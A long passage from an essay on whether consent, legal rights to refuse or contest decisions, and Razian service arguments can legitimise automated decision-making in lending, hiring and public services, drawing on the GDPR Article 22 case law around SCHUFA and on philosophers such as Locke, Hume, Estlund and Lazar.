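Suppose Ruth's form said that the lender would use software "to assess your application and improve our services". Assessing her application has a clear scope, but improving services could include selling her score to an insurer or using her file to train a model for a different product. She can't have agreed to uses that neither she nor the lender had thought of.

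The scope of consent is a particular problem with software because software changes. A patient who agrees to an operation knows roughly what the surgeon will do. But an employee who agrees in March to let a program schedule her shifts may find that by June an update lets it report her for lateness. Her consent in March doesn't cover the reporting, so her employer would need to ask her again.

Withdrawal has natural limits. A patient can change her mind before an operation but can't undo it afterwards, and Ruth can cancel her application only until the lender decides. These limits are more worrying when a system keeps exercising power over someone. The employee could in theory withdraw her consent to the scheduling program at any time, but if she has to resign to do so, she faces much the same choice as at the start, because she still has rent to pay. Some laws give people a right to object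 or to ask for a human decision, but such a right helps her only if she can use it without losing her job.

### Having no reasonable alternative

Stone and Mittelstadt, like Olsaretti, tie voluntariness to a person's alternatives, which they say must be reasonable. They take this condition partly from the philosopher A. John Simmons. They describe three ways people can lack a reasonable alternative to an automated system. There may be only one provider, as when a court uses a risk score and the defendant can't choose another court. Every provider may use an automated system. Or a provider without one may be out of reach, like a school that admits pupils without an algorithm but is too far away to attend.

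People with little money are the most likely to be in the last position. An applicant with savings can spend a month looking for a lender whose staff read every file, but Ruth needs a car by Monday. If the legitimacy of these systems depends on consent, the same software may be legitimate when used on the richer applicant but not on Ruth.

As it stands, this condition is too strict. A patient with a fatal tumour and only one possible surgeon has no reasonable alternative to the operation, yet her consent is valid. The surgeon didn't give her the tumour, and his offer improves her position. In a related case from the philosopher David Enoch, Goodguy agrees to pay a bodyguard because Badguy has threatened him, but he still owes the bodyguard the money. By contrast, Dougherty (2019) discusses a bully who seeks his victim's consent and himself makes refusal worse for her, by threatening to smash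 her glasses if she refuses.

The lender is in some ways like the surgeon. It didn't break Ruth's car, and its offer gives her a chance she wouldn't otherwise have. But suppose the surgeon would operate only if the patient let him film her for an advertisement. She validly consents to the operation, but her consent to the filming is doubtful, because he used her need for the operation to get it. So it matters whether automated scoring is more like the operation or the filming. If reading files by hand would make small loans unaffordable, scoring is part of what makes the offer possible. If the lender could have somebody read Ruth's file for £10 but refuses in order to discourage objections, it is using her need for a loan to make her accept the scoring.

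### Ten employers and one model

Companies often answer complaints about their software by saying that anyone who dislikes it can go elsewhere. The strength of this answer depends on how the other companies make their decisions.

As with the ten lenders and their credit score, a shared model makes it much likelier that everyone refuses the same person. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and a qualified applicant called Priya applies to ten employers. The chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion if their models err independently, but 10% if they share one model and give it the same information. In between, what matters is the number of independent models rather than the number of employers:

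| Independent models among the ten employers | Chance that all ten wrongly reject Priya | Expected number rejected by all, per million qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.0001 |

Researchers call the situation in the first row an algorithmic monoculture. Employers can come close to it even when they buy different products. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tests the hypothesis that systems fail the same people more often when they share training data or an underlying model. Priya will rarely know any of this, and because she sees ten company names, she may reasonably think she has ten separate chances.

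Bommasani and colleagues had records of more than four million applications to 156 employers that all used software from pymetrics, so they could follow the same person from one employer to the next. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any. The software turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so if the ten decisions were independent, it would reject only about one applicant in 6,000 from all ten positions (0.418¹⁰). The comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but the researchers' own baseline accounts for this and was also well below the rate they observed.

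They then ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, but nobody applies for 495 kinds of job. When the researchers limited each person to the kinds of jobs similar applicants had applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

These figures don't show how many of the rejections were mistakes. Some applicants really are weaker than others, and ten human recruiters would also tend to agree about them. People who find a job usually stop applying, so those who apply ten times may be weaker than average. Bommasani and colleagues respond with data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms and found that rejections by different firms were close to independent.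 But the researchers had made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, so the firms had less reason to reject the same ones. The pymetrics data show that applying elsewhere gave applicants fewer fresh chances than they might have thought, but not how much of this the software caused.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) raises a deeper objection. Suppose there are 1,000 qualified applicants like Priya and 900 jobs. Whether employers all share one model or each use a different one, 100 people end up without work. Sharing a model only changes who they are. And under a shared ranking, one rejection doesn't mean Priya will be rejected everywhere. If she comes second at one firm, that firm hires the person above her, and she is now first in line at the next.

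This is right about the number of jobs, and it shows that the table exaggerates how many more people a shared model would leave unemployed. It applies less well to lending, because the number of loans isn't fixed, and more good borrowers might get one if lenders judged independently. The objection also covers only one round of hiring. Suppose the 900 jobs come up again every year. If the shared model never changes, the same 100 people miss out each time, whereas if each year's errors are independent of the last, we should expect only one of the 1,000 people to miss out three years running (0.1³ = 0.001). Hedden and Raghavan note that firms regularly experiment with their algorithms, which could help the 100, although a new version might not correct the error that kept them out.

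More varied software would protect Priya from any one model's mistakes, but it wouldn't make her consent to automated screening voluntary. If ten employers use ten different models, she can avoid any one model but will still be screened by software. To refuse, she would need a realistic option of working for an employer whose staff read applications themselves.

### Does carrying on count as agreeing?

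Few people have expressly agreed to be governed by their country's laws either, so philosophers have long looked for substitutes for express consent. John Locke proposed tacit consent. In *Second Treatise of Government*, he holds that anybody who uses any part of a government's territory, even by lodging there for a week or traveling on the highway, tacitly consents to obey its laws. This consent lasts only as long as the use does, so someone who has consented only tacitly is free to join another country once he sells his land and leaves. Express consent, by contrast, is permanently binding.

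The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that staying put can express consent only if a person thinks he has a choice. A poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can't move abroad. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Staying on board doesn't show that the man consents to the captain's authority. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws.

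In 1976 Simmons described when silence amounts to consent. A company chairman says that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks if anybody objects. Nobody speaks, so everyone present has agreed. Their silence counts as consent because they know the chairman is asking for it, they know how long they have to object, and objecting is easy and would do them little harm.

Online platforms often say that anybody who continues to use the service accepts its new terms. Suppose a marketplace emails its sellers to say that from 1 June software will decide which accounts to suspend. Many sellers won't open the email, so they won't know they have been asked to consent. A seller who objects can only close her account, and if she finds 90% of her customers on the marketplace, she is in much the same position as the man on the ship. Somebody who sells an old bicycle there once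 a year can leave easily, so if she has read the email and stays, it is fair to say that she has accepted the new rule. Continued use can therefore be consent from one user and not from another, and the marketplace can't tell which from its login records.

Silence also doesn't show consent when software leaves people no way to resist. Lazar, in *Lecture I* (2024), discusses platforms that prevent unwanted behaviour instead of punishing it. One virtual world run by Meta stops users' avatars from getting too close to each other. Lazar argues that when people could resist a rule and don't, they show at least a minimal endorsement of whoever made it. Users who can't break a rule don't show that endorsement by following it.

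Locke's highway example suggests another defense of these platforms. If you benefit from a service, perhaps you owe it to the other users to follow its rules. That could explain why a seller shouldn't post fake reviews even if she never read the terms. But this would be a duty of fairness, which she would have whether or not she had agreed to anything.

### What people would agree to

When a patient arrives at hospital unconscious, doctors treat her because she would agree if she could. Omar's council might defend its software in a similar way. Suppose a caseworker takes six weeks to decide and wrongly refuses 5% of eligible tenants, while the software takes two days and wrongly refuses 10%. A tenant facing eviction in a month would surely choose the software, since a correct decision in six weeks would come too late.

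This is called hypothetical consent, and it gives the council a reason to use the software, but it isn't agreement. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the example of a man who doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable and would have sold it for $100 if anyone had offered. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. The fact that he would have accepted $100 on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to make him sell at that price on Wednesday. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that in cases like the unconscious patient's, an act is justified by whatever makes it worth consenting to, not by the fact that the person would consent. On that view, the council should justify its software by saying that it prevents evictions.

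Hypothetical consent is still useful when we know what a particular person wants and can't ask her. If the patient's family knows that she is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, that should count for more than what most patients would choose. But the council could ask the tenants. A tenant who has three months before her rent is due might well prefer the caseworker. If the form let tenants choose between two days and six weeks, the council would have real consent from each group.

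### What people ought to agree to

The philosopher David Estlund proposes a newer substitute in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*. Consent has no effect if somebody extracts it by force or deception, and Estlund asks why refusal should always have effect, however bad the reasons for it. In his example, a flight attendant starts organising the survivors of a plane crash to help the injured. She tells Joe to follow her instructions. He refuses, although he has no better plan and people will die without his help. Estlund thinks Joe is under her authority anyway, because his refusal was wrong and therefore has no effect. Joe has the same duties as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

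A similar case could arise with software. After an earthquake, a program that has data on every road and hospital sends ambulances where they will save the most lives, but one driver ignores it because he dislikes taking orders from a computer. Under Estlund's argument, the driver would be subject to the emergency service's authority if the service had good grounds to rely on the program.

This is much harder to extend to Ruth. She does nothing wrong by preferring that a person read her file, so her refusal would stand. Omar's tenants are a closer case. Reading 5,000 files at ten minutes each takes 833 hours, and a tenant with a routine claim who insists on a full human review delays people who may be about to lose their homes. Perhaps that tenant ought to accept the software's answer. But a tenant whose circumstances the software can't represent has good reason to insist, and the council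 often can't tell the two kinds of tenant apart until somebody has read the file.

A more general difficulty is that people can be wrong to refuse something and still be entitled to refuse it. It might be mean of you not to lend Renzo your car when he is desperate to reach the airport, but he still has no right to take it. Anyone who relies on normative consent has to explain why Joe's refusal is different. Edmundson (2011) argues that even with Estlund's addition, consent theories can't claim enough of the virtues of real consent to justify political obligation. Automated decisions add a practical danger, because the organisation that wants to use the software would usually decide which objections were wrongful, and it would have a strong incentive to classify many of them that way.

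### Taking people at their word

Some people do consent to automated decisions. They choose music apps, navigation and dating services, and many would be annoyed to be told that their choice was invalid because they hadn't read the terms. They know roughly what the service does, can delete it whenever they like, and rely on the company's reputation and consumer law to rule out anything outrageous, so stopping them for their own good would be paternalistic.

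Stone and Mittelstadt accept part of this. They think different kinds of power need different justifications, and that consent can at best legitimize systems that make less consequential decisions, since people can reasonably go without what those systems offer. But high stakes don't always rule consent out. Suppose a woman puts her savings into a fund that software manages. She knows she could lose a third of the money, and her bank offers the same investments with a human manager for a slightly higher fee. She has a real alternative, and the loss would fall mainly on her. Her consent seems better than that of a man who needs a cheap parking permit and can apply only through an automated system.

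Lazar objects that even if each user chooses freely, their choices don't add up to permission to govern a society. In *Algorithms and the justification of power*, MacInnes reports three replies Lazar gave in a seminar to the claim that users consent. First, algorithms have become so important to daily life that opting out isn't reasonable for most people. Second, people who do opt out still live with the effects, as when somebody who avoids Twitter has to put up with the polarisation it may cause. Third, competition wouldn't solve the problem, because a platform that treats people badly can't justify itself by pointing to a better one.

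The second reply is the strongest. Suppose 2,000 drivers a day follow a navigation app down a quiet street to save two minutes each. Every driver has agreed to use the app. The people who live on the street haven't, and telling them they are free not to install it would be no answer. The drivers' consent gives the app authority to direct them, but not to impose the extra traffic on the residents.

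Whether the third reply works depends on what the platform is doing. Competition is a good answer to complaints about taste, but it doesn't excuse treating people in ways that would be wrong without their consent. A noisy café can tell customers who want quiet to try the one next door, but an employer that tolerates harassment can't answer its staff's complaints by telling them to work elsewhere.

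Lazar holds that the right to govern comes from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. *Lecture I* applies this view to the board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. Lazar considers many of the board's rulings reasonable and its procedures good, but argues that it lacks the authority to govern because Facebook alone decided to give it power.

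Lazar defines governing as setting and enforcing the rules of an institution or community. This helps to answer the objection that supermarkets also affect people who never shop there, yet nobody thinks a supermarket needs a public vote before it opens. A supermarket has little say in how its customers treat one another, while a social network decides who can speak to whom and which posts people see. A single lender is more like the supermarket. But if every lender in the country relied on one company's score, that company would in effect be setting the terms on which people can borrow, and Ruth could hardly authorise that by ticking a box on one form.

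Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, suggests starting with the options that people must have to avoid oppression. This suits the problems with consent rather well. We would ask what choices Ruth was entitled to and whether the lender and its competitors left her with them, instead of whether she agreed to the scoring. This approach also avoids a problem MacInnes raises with Lazar's view, that collective self-determination can conflict with individual freedom. For example, a majority might vote to ban an app that a minority had freely chosen and that harmed nobody else.

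### What nobody can agree to

The clearest limit on even perfect consent is that people can waive only their own rights. Locke used this against the idea that our ancestors' agreements bind us, arguing that a father can't give away his son's liberty any more than a stranger's. The operator of MJ Rathbun accepted the risks of running an AI agent, but couldn't accept them for Scott Shambaugh. Lena can't consent for her pupils, and an employer that signs a contract with a software company hasn't obtained consent from the people who will apply for its jobs.

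This limit covers more than it may seem to, because information about one person is often information about others. If you let an assistant read all your messages, it also reads what your friends wrote to you in confidence. A man who sends his DNA to a company reveals much about his brother's risk of disease. His consent may be informed and voluntary, but his brother can still complain if the company sells a prediction of that risk to an insurer.

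The other limit concerns a person's own future. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the state should generally leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves, but he made an exception for someone who sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and that this reason doesn't apply when a man chooses to give up all future use of that freedom.

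Lazar himself says that using a platform is nothing like this. Some restrictions on one's future choices are also different. A gambler who has software block him from betting sites for a year gives up one kind of choice for a limited time, and probably has more control over his life as a result. Mill's exception would cover an agreement that gave an AI agent permanent, irrevocable control over someone's money, home and medical care. If that person changed their mind after a month, nobody could use their earlier consent to hold them to the agreement.

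Ordinary products are unlikely to require anything so extreme, but people can gradually reach a similar position. Suppose Ruth lets an agent run her finances when she is 60 and keeps the right to dismiss it at any time. Mill's argument doesn't make this agreement void, because she can reverse her decision. But by the time she is 75, the agent may have moved her savings between a dozen accounts and negotiated contracts she has never seen. She can still dismiss the agent with one tap, but she may not dare to if she no longer knows what she owns or which bills are due.

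## Can people refuse, contest or withdraw from automated decisions?

Ruth can dismiss an agent she hired, but she didn't hire the lender's scoring software, so her power over it depends on the law. The law could let her find out that software is judging her, refuse to be judged by it, get reasons for its decision, and have a human decide again. Most current rules protect the power to refuse less than the other three.

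### A ban with three exceptions

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. Even then she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result.

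A customer who explicitly consents to a lender's automated decision therefore keeps her right to challenge it. Under the GDPR, she can also withdraw consent at any time, and her consent may not be valid if a company demands it as a condition of dealing with her. A lender that relies on consent should therefore offer another way to apply. If the lender relies on one of the other two exceptions, however, she has no consent to withdraw.

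*Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) describes a long dispute over whether Article 22 is a ban or a right that people have to invoke. If a bank's software unlawfully refuses 10,000 people and 50 of them object, a right that people have to invoke protects only those 50, while a ban protects all 10,000. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 is a ban.

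### Seven years after a refused loan

OQ is the court's name for a woman who wanted to borrow €5,000. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* gives the dates of her case:

1. In July 2018 she applied to TeamBank. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". It turned her down, although SCHUFA had no record of her failing to pay a debt.
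2. In August she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its methods in general terms, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It added that the banks made the actual decisions.
3. In October she complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who decided in June 2020 that SCHUFA had told her enough.
4. In July 2020 she took the commissioner to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the Court of Justice whether a score could itself be an automated decision.
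5. In December 2023 the Court of Justice answered that it could.
6. In late 2025 the Wiesbaden court ordered the commissioner to make SCHUFA explain her score.

SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. If the Court of Justice of the EU had accepted this, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score and the bank didn't know how it worked. The court prevented this by treating the score itself as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

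OQ won the right to an explanation but did not win a loan. The explanation would concern a score that SCHUFA had told the Court of Justice it had already erased. The Wiesbaden court also allowed an appeal. Complaining to a regulator is free, but OQ needed lawyers and more than seven years to get this far.

Later applicants can rely on her case, but they may still have to prove that a lender relied heavily on their score. In March 2025 a court in Bamberg inferred such reliance from banks' letters and the way SCHUFA sells its scores, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. The court barred SCHUFA from scoring the claimant by purely automated means. In April a regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), ordered a credit agency to explain which data had affected a woman's score and by how much. The same month another regional court, LG München II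 (2025), dismissed a similar claim because it found no automated decision. It also accepted the trade secrecy argument.

### Finding out

The GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, the logic behind them and their likely consequences. But when vzbv (2025), the federation of German consumer organisations, surveyed German consumers who had been turned down for a loan or an instalment purchase, 40% said they had been given no reason, and another 24% said they had been given one they couldn't understand. Some of these refusals may not have involved an automated decision, but people who don't know that a score counted against them have little reason to write to the credit bureau SCHUFA, and vzbv wants companies to be required to tell them.

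The EU's AI Act will add a duty to tell people when a "high-risk" system makes or helps make a decision about them. Most software for assessing people's credit counts as high-risk. The duty is broader than Article 22 because it applies even if a human makes the final decision. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that a deal in May 2026 changed the duty's start date, and the National Law Review reported in July that the resulting law postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027.

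### Refusing

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 that would have let companies call automation necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. The member states' governments then dropped the change from a February 2026 draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, which welcomed the removal. Negotiations continued that spring, and Article 22 stays as it is unless the governments and the European Parliament agree to change it.

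The SCHUFA ruling left credit scoring banned unless an exception in Article 22 applied, and Germany responded by using one. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the government planned a new section 37a of the data protection act. From 20 November 2026 this section authorises scoring, with conditions on transparency and on the data that agencies may use. German applicants get clearer rules, but they will find it harder to repeat a victory like the one in Bamberg.

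Britain has gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The new articles have applied since February 2026. A company may now automate most significant decisions without consent if it tells people and lets them comment, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Consent still matters for sensitive data such as health records. But for an ordinary loan like Ruth's, the lender no longer needs the consent she gave by ticking the box, and leaving it blank wouldn't give her a right to have a person decide.

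California's privacy regulator has written rules for software that replaces human decisions about things like loans, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people before using it, explain its results on request and let people opt out. But a business needn't offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. Employers also needn't offer one for hiring software that only assesses how well someone would do the job, as long as it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Priya might therefore have no right to opt out.

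| Rules | Is refusal a right? | What it costs the person | Who or what is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Yes, unless one of the three exceptions applies | No fee, but perhaps a long wait or no contract | Decisions with real human involvement |
| EU, AI Act | No, she can only ask for an explanation | The time it takes to ask and follow up | Systems that aren't high-risk, and those that run critical infrastructure |
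| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Usually not, except for some uses of sensitive data | No fee to contest, but the decision may stand meanwhile | Decisions with meaningful human involvement |
| California | Yes, unless the business offers a human appeal or another exception applies | The business may not punish her, but she may wait longer | Most small businesses, non-profits, public bodies, and most customer data held by banks |

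Because of the last exemption, California's rules don't apply to many loans, even though they list lending as a covered decision. An older federal law does at least require American lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal.

None of these rules requires human decisions to be as fast as automated ones. If a lender decides automatically in a minute but takes three weeks when a person decides, someone who needs a car loan by Monday can't realistically refuse automation.

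### Getting reasons

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Yet the little information CK received suggested that her credit was very good. In 2019 a court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain the assessment properly. The company gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment because it thought the company had done enough.

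Her case reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. They must be able to understand it, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

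The Court of Justice of the EU suggested that it may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose Ruth's estimated risk of 20% would have been 11% without her job changes, or 14% if she had lived at her address for longer. Both are below the 15% threshold, so either would have got her the loan. The lender could truthfully tell her about the address and never mention the job changes, even though they raised her estimated risk more. She would then never get to explain that she had moved between agencies while visiting the same patients. The Wiesbaden court's order guards against this because, according to PPC Land, it requires SCHUFA to rank the factors by their influence.

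Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to have the deployer explain the role a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies even if a human made the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. Its start date is unclear. The article isn't in the chapter that legislators postponed, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules on which systems count as high-risk are in that chapter, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

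The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know how an institution makes decisions so that they can plan for them beforehand, and spot and challenge mistakes afterwards. On this view, an explanation has to reach Ruth in time to help with her next application, but OQ's came much too late.

Lazar is more concerned with what institutions owe the public. In the paper announced in MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, he argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque software may make this impossible. A credit bureau could meet much of this demand by publishing its rules, even if it never wrote to Ruth. Helpful letters to individuals could still leave the public with no idea how the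 bureau treated applicants as a whole.

SCHUFA's new score, introduced in 2026, uses only 12 published factors, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card and the number of recent credit enquiries (PwC Legal). vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects complaints about the score from consumer advice centres. A man with over €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts scored 695 out of 999. Another wanted to know what his home had to do with his finances. vzbv chose especially striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are, but they support Lazar by showing that people can challenge a rule once they can see it.

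Publishing the factors did less for individuals. Some people who wrote to SCHUFA received a general reply or none at all, and one could correct the date he moved into his home only by paying for an official certificate. Others felt they had to avoid switching to cheaper providers because it might lower their scores. People may also be able to correct only the data behind a score, not the score itself. LG Landshut's *Keine Berichtigung von Score-Werten* (2025) records a regional court's view that a score is a value judgement and so can't be "incorrect".

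### Having a human decide again

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a stronger right to contest credit decisions. When a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing, Article 18(8), as reproduced by Lawplayer, lets the consumer ask the lender for an explanation, give their point of view and request a review of the decision. The assessment needn't be *solely* automated, so a lender can't avoid this duty by having an employee sign the refusal. National rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). The consumer still can't refuse the automated assessment, and the lender may reach the same decision after the review.

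A decision still counts as automated if the people involved have no real influence on it. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in blocking drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud, so the court treated the blocks as automated decisions.

In a 2020 article, the law professor Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He argues that human decision-makers can also be biased and opaque, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one based on statistically accurate estimates, might serve people better. Huq is right that people shouldn't have to accept a less accurate decision just because a human made it. But, as Ruth's case shows, a lender using a calibrated score can still turn down good borrowers. She couldn't check the calibration herself, and even a regulator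 would have no repayment records for the people refused.

Huq's objection is also stronger against having humans decide every case than against letting them hear appeals. Suppose software refuses 240 people, 40 of them by mistake, for example because a stranger's debt is in their file. A reviewer reverses half of the mistaken refusals, but also a tenth of the 200 correct ones. If she reviews all 240, she fixes 20 mistakes and makes 20 new ones.

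Now suppose she reviews only people who ask, and that half of the 40 ask but only a tenth of the 200. She fixes ten mistakes and makes two. She is now useful because people often know when something in their file is wrong. But if they don't know why the lender refused them, they can't tell whether to ask for a review. If half of each group then asks, she fixes ten mistakes and makes ten. A right to review is therefore much more useful to people who also have a right to know the reasons for the decision.

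### How often people use these rights

There is little evidence about how often people use Article 22, partly because the GDPR doesn't make companies publish how many people ask for a human review or how often the review changes the decision. When vzbv invited the public to report unexplained credit refusals, it received 61 reports in just over four months, although its survey suggested that lenders and shops had refused credit to about 900,000 adults. Few people answer such appeals, so the number of reports doesn't show how many people asked the companies for a review.

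Better figures exist for American health insurance, although they cover decisions made with and without AI. The research organisation KFF found that private Medicare plans denied about 3.2 million requests for prior approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials and at least partly won 81.7% of those appeals, or about 306,000. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't. But even if appeals would have overturned only one in five of the other denials, that would be about 565,000 more, nearly twice as many as were actually overturned.

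## What besides consent could make automated authority legitimate?

An appeal can correct a decision without showing that the organisation had any right to make it. Valid consent would show that, but people often can't give it because they don't know about an automated system or have no reasonable alternative to it. Political philosophers face a similar problem with governments, which few people have agreed to obey, and have proposed several other grounds for legitimate authority. Some of these may also apply to a council or company that uses software to make decisions.

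### Who, how and what for

Lazar asks three questions about power: what people use it for, how they use it, and who uses it. People can answer the first by using power for good ends. The second concerns procedure, such as treating like cases alike, giving reasons and allowing challenges. The third is whether the people deciding are entitled to decide.

Accuracy and fairness bear only on the first two questions. Stone and Mittelstadt made this point with their example of the friend whose money you would invest better than she does but have no right to manage.

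The example counts less against a lender, which is deciding about its own money, than against a company that takes over somebody else's decision. During the Covid-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps worked properly on most phones only if they used a protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but couldn't support the work of human contact tracers. Lazar objects that this choice belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, though he leaves open whether the companies struck the right balance.

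An institution can also explain a decision without answering the third question. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar calls an account of why an act was permissible "mere justification". Omar's council might prove to a tenant that it was right to refuse her a grant, and she could still ask why a software company had written the rules.

An automated system should sometimes keep running even if it lacks authority. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that South Africa's apartheid regime had no right to rule but was justified in enforcing the law against murder. Similarly, if an unauthorised program is all that keeps a city's ambulances running, the city should leave it on while deciding who ought to control it.

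### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that serving people well could give someone authority over them. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer is known as the service conception. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its three conditions:

1. **Normal justification.** The person conforms better to the reasons that already apply to her if she tries to follow the authority's directives than if she doesn't.
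2. **Independence.** On this matter, it is better for her to conform to those reasons than to decide for herself.
3. **Dependence.** The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to her.

Suppose two of Ruth's patients need an early visit each morning, and she ought to go first to the one at greater risk. On her own, she chooses correctly on 70 mornings out of 100. Her agency's scheduling program chooses correctly on 85, so following it would halve her mistakes, but only if she follows it even when she disagrees. If she obeys only when its choice matches hers, she will still be right on 70 mornings. Raz therefore applied the preemption view to actions as well as beliefs, so that a directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons.

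The two percentages show that the first condition holds on average, provided that all mistakes matter equally. If the program's 15 mistakes did twice as much harm on average as Ruth's 30, it would have no advantage. The average may also hide mornings on which she is the better judge. Perhaps on 20 of the 100 mornings she knows something that isn't in the records, such as that a patient sounded confused on the telephone:

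| | Program is right | Ruth is right | Ruth follows the program only on routine mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 routine mornings | 76 (95%) | 52 (65%) | 76 |
| 20 unusual mornings | 9 (45%) | 18 (90%) | 18 |
| All 100 mornings | 85 | 70 | 94 |

On these figures, the first condition holds on routine mornings but not on unusual ones. Ruth needs to recognise the unusual mornings, though she needn't be very good at it. If she trusts herself on all 20 of them, she makes nine more correct choices than if she follows the program. She loses an average of 0.3 correct choices for each routine morning she mistakes for an unusual one. Following the program every day would be better only if she made that mistake on more than 30 of the 80 routine mornings.

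The second condition matters more if the program also advises Ruth on whether to leave nursing. Raz held that people partly create the value in their lives by choosing their own projects and relationships. It can therefore be better to make such a choice badly than to let someone else make it well. It is also unclear what being right 85% of the time would mean here, since nursing may be worthwhile for Ruth partly because she chose it.

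Raz later added that an authority's legitimacy must be "knowable to its subjects". If the agency keeps the program's results secret, Ruth has little reason to believe the figure of 85%. She could keep her own record of how often the program is right. But even if she knew that she was right 70% of the time, she would need to learn the right answer on about 50 mornings to have an 80% chance of showing, with a standard statistical test, that the program was better. Often she will never learn it, because she can't find out what would have happened if she had visited the other patient first.

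Kirby argues that Raz can't consistently keep this requirement, because Raz also defended governments that promote true values among citizens who don't believe in them, and those citizens can't be expected to see that such a government has authority. The requirement means that people who accept an authority still rely on their own judgement, much as they do when they choose a reliable tool. It seems worth keeping for automated systems, because without it a program could have authority over people who had every reason to distrust it.

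Very advanced AI may be unable to meet Raz's standard for legitimate authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) notes that Raz doesn't require people to understand an authority's reasoning, but does require them to be able to assess its record. People might not be able to tell whether a system far more capable than they are was governing them well.

The service conception also gives much less support to the credit score used by Ruth's lender than to her agency's scheduling program. The program helps Ruth do what she already has reason to do, whereas the score helps the lender pursue its own aims. At most, then, the score has authority over the loan officer.

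Even where a system serves the people it directs, they may have a claim to decide for themselves. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) argues that sound outcomes can't fully explain the authority of democratic decisions. If a town votes for the slower of two bus routes, the council shouldn't build the faster one merely because a program has shown it is better.

### Could the software itself have authority?

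Ruth's agency told her to use the program and would discipline her for ignoring it. So although she might say that she is obeying the program, the authority, if there is any, seems to belong to the agency.

Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, examine what a system would need to have authority in its own right. On Raz's view, an authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to identify what those directives require without weighing the reasons for and against them. A message telling Ruth to visit Mr Shah first easily meets both conditions. Rabanos and Spaić add that an authority must be able to issue directives in the first place. This condition is harder to meet, because legal theorists have generally thought that a command expresses somebody's will, and Rabanos and Spaić argue that chatbots have no intentions.

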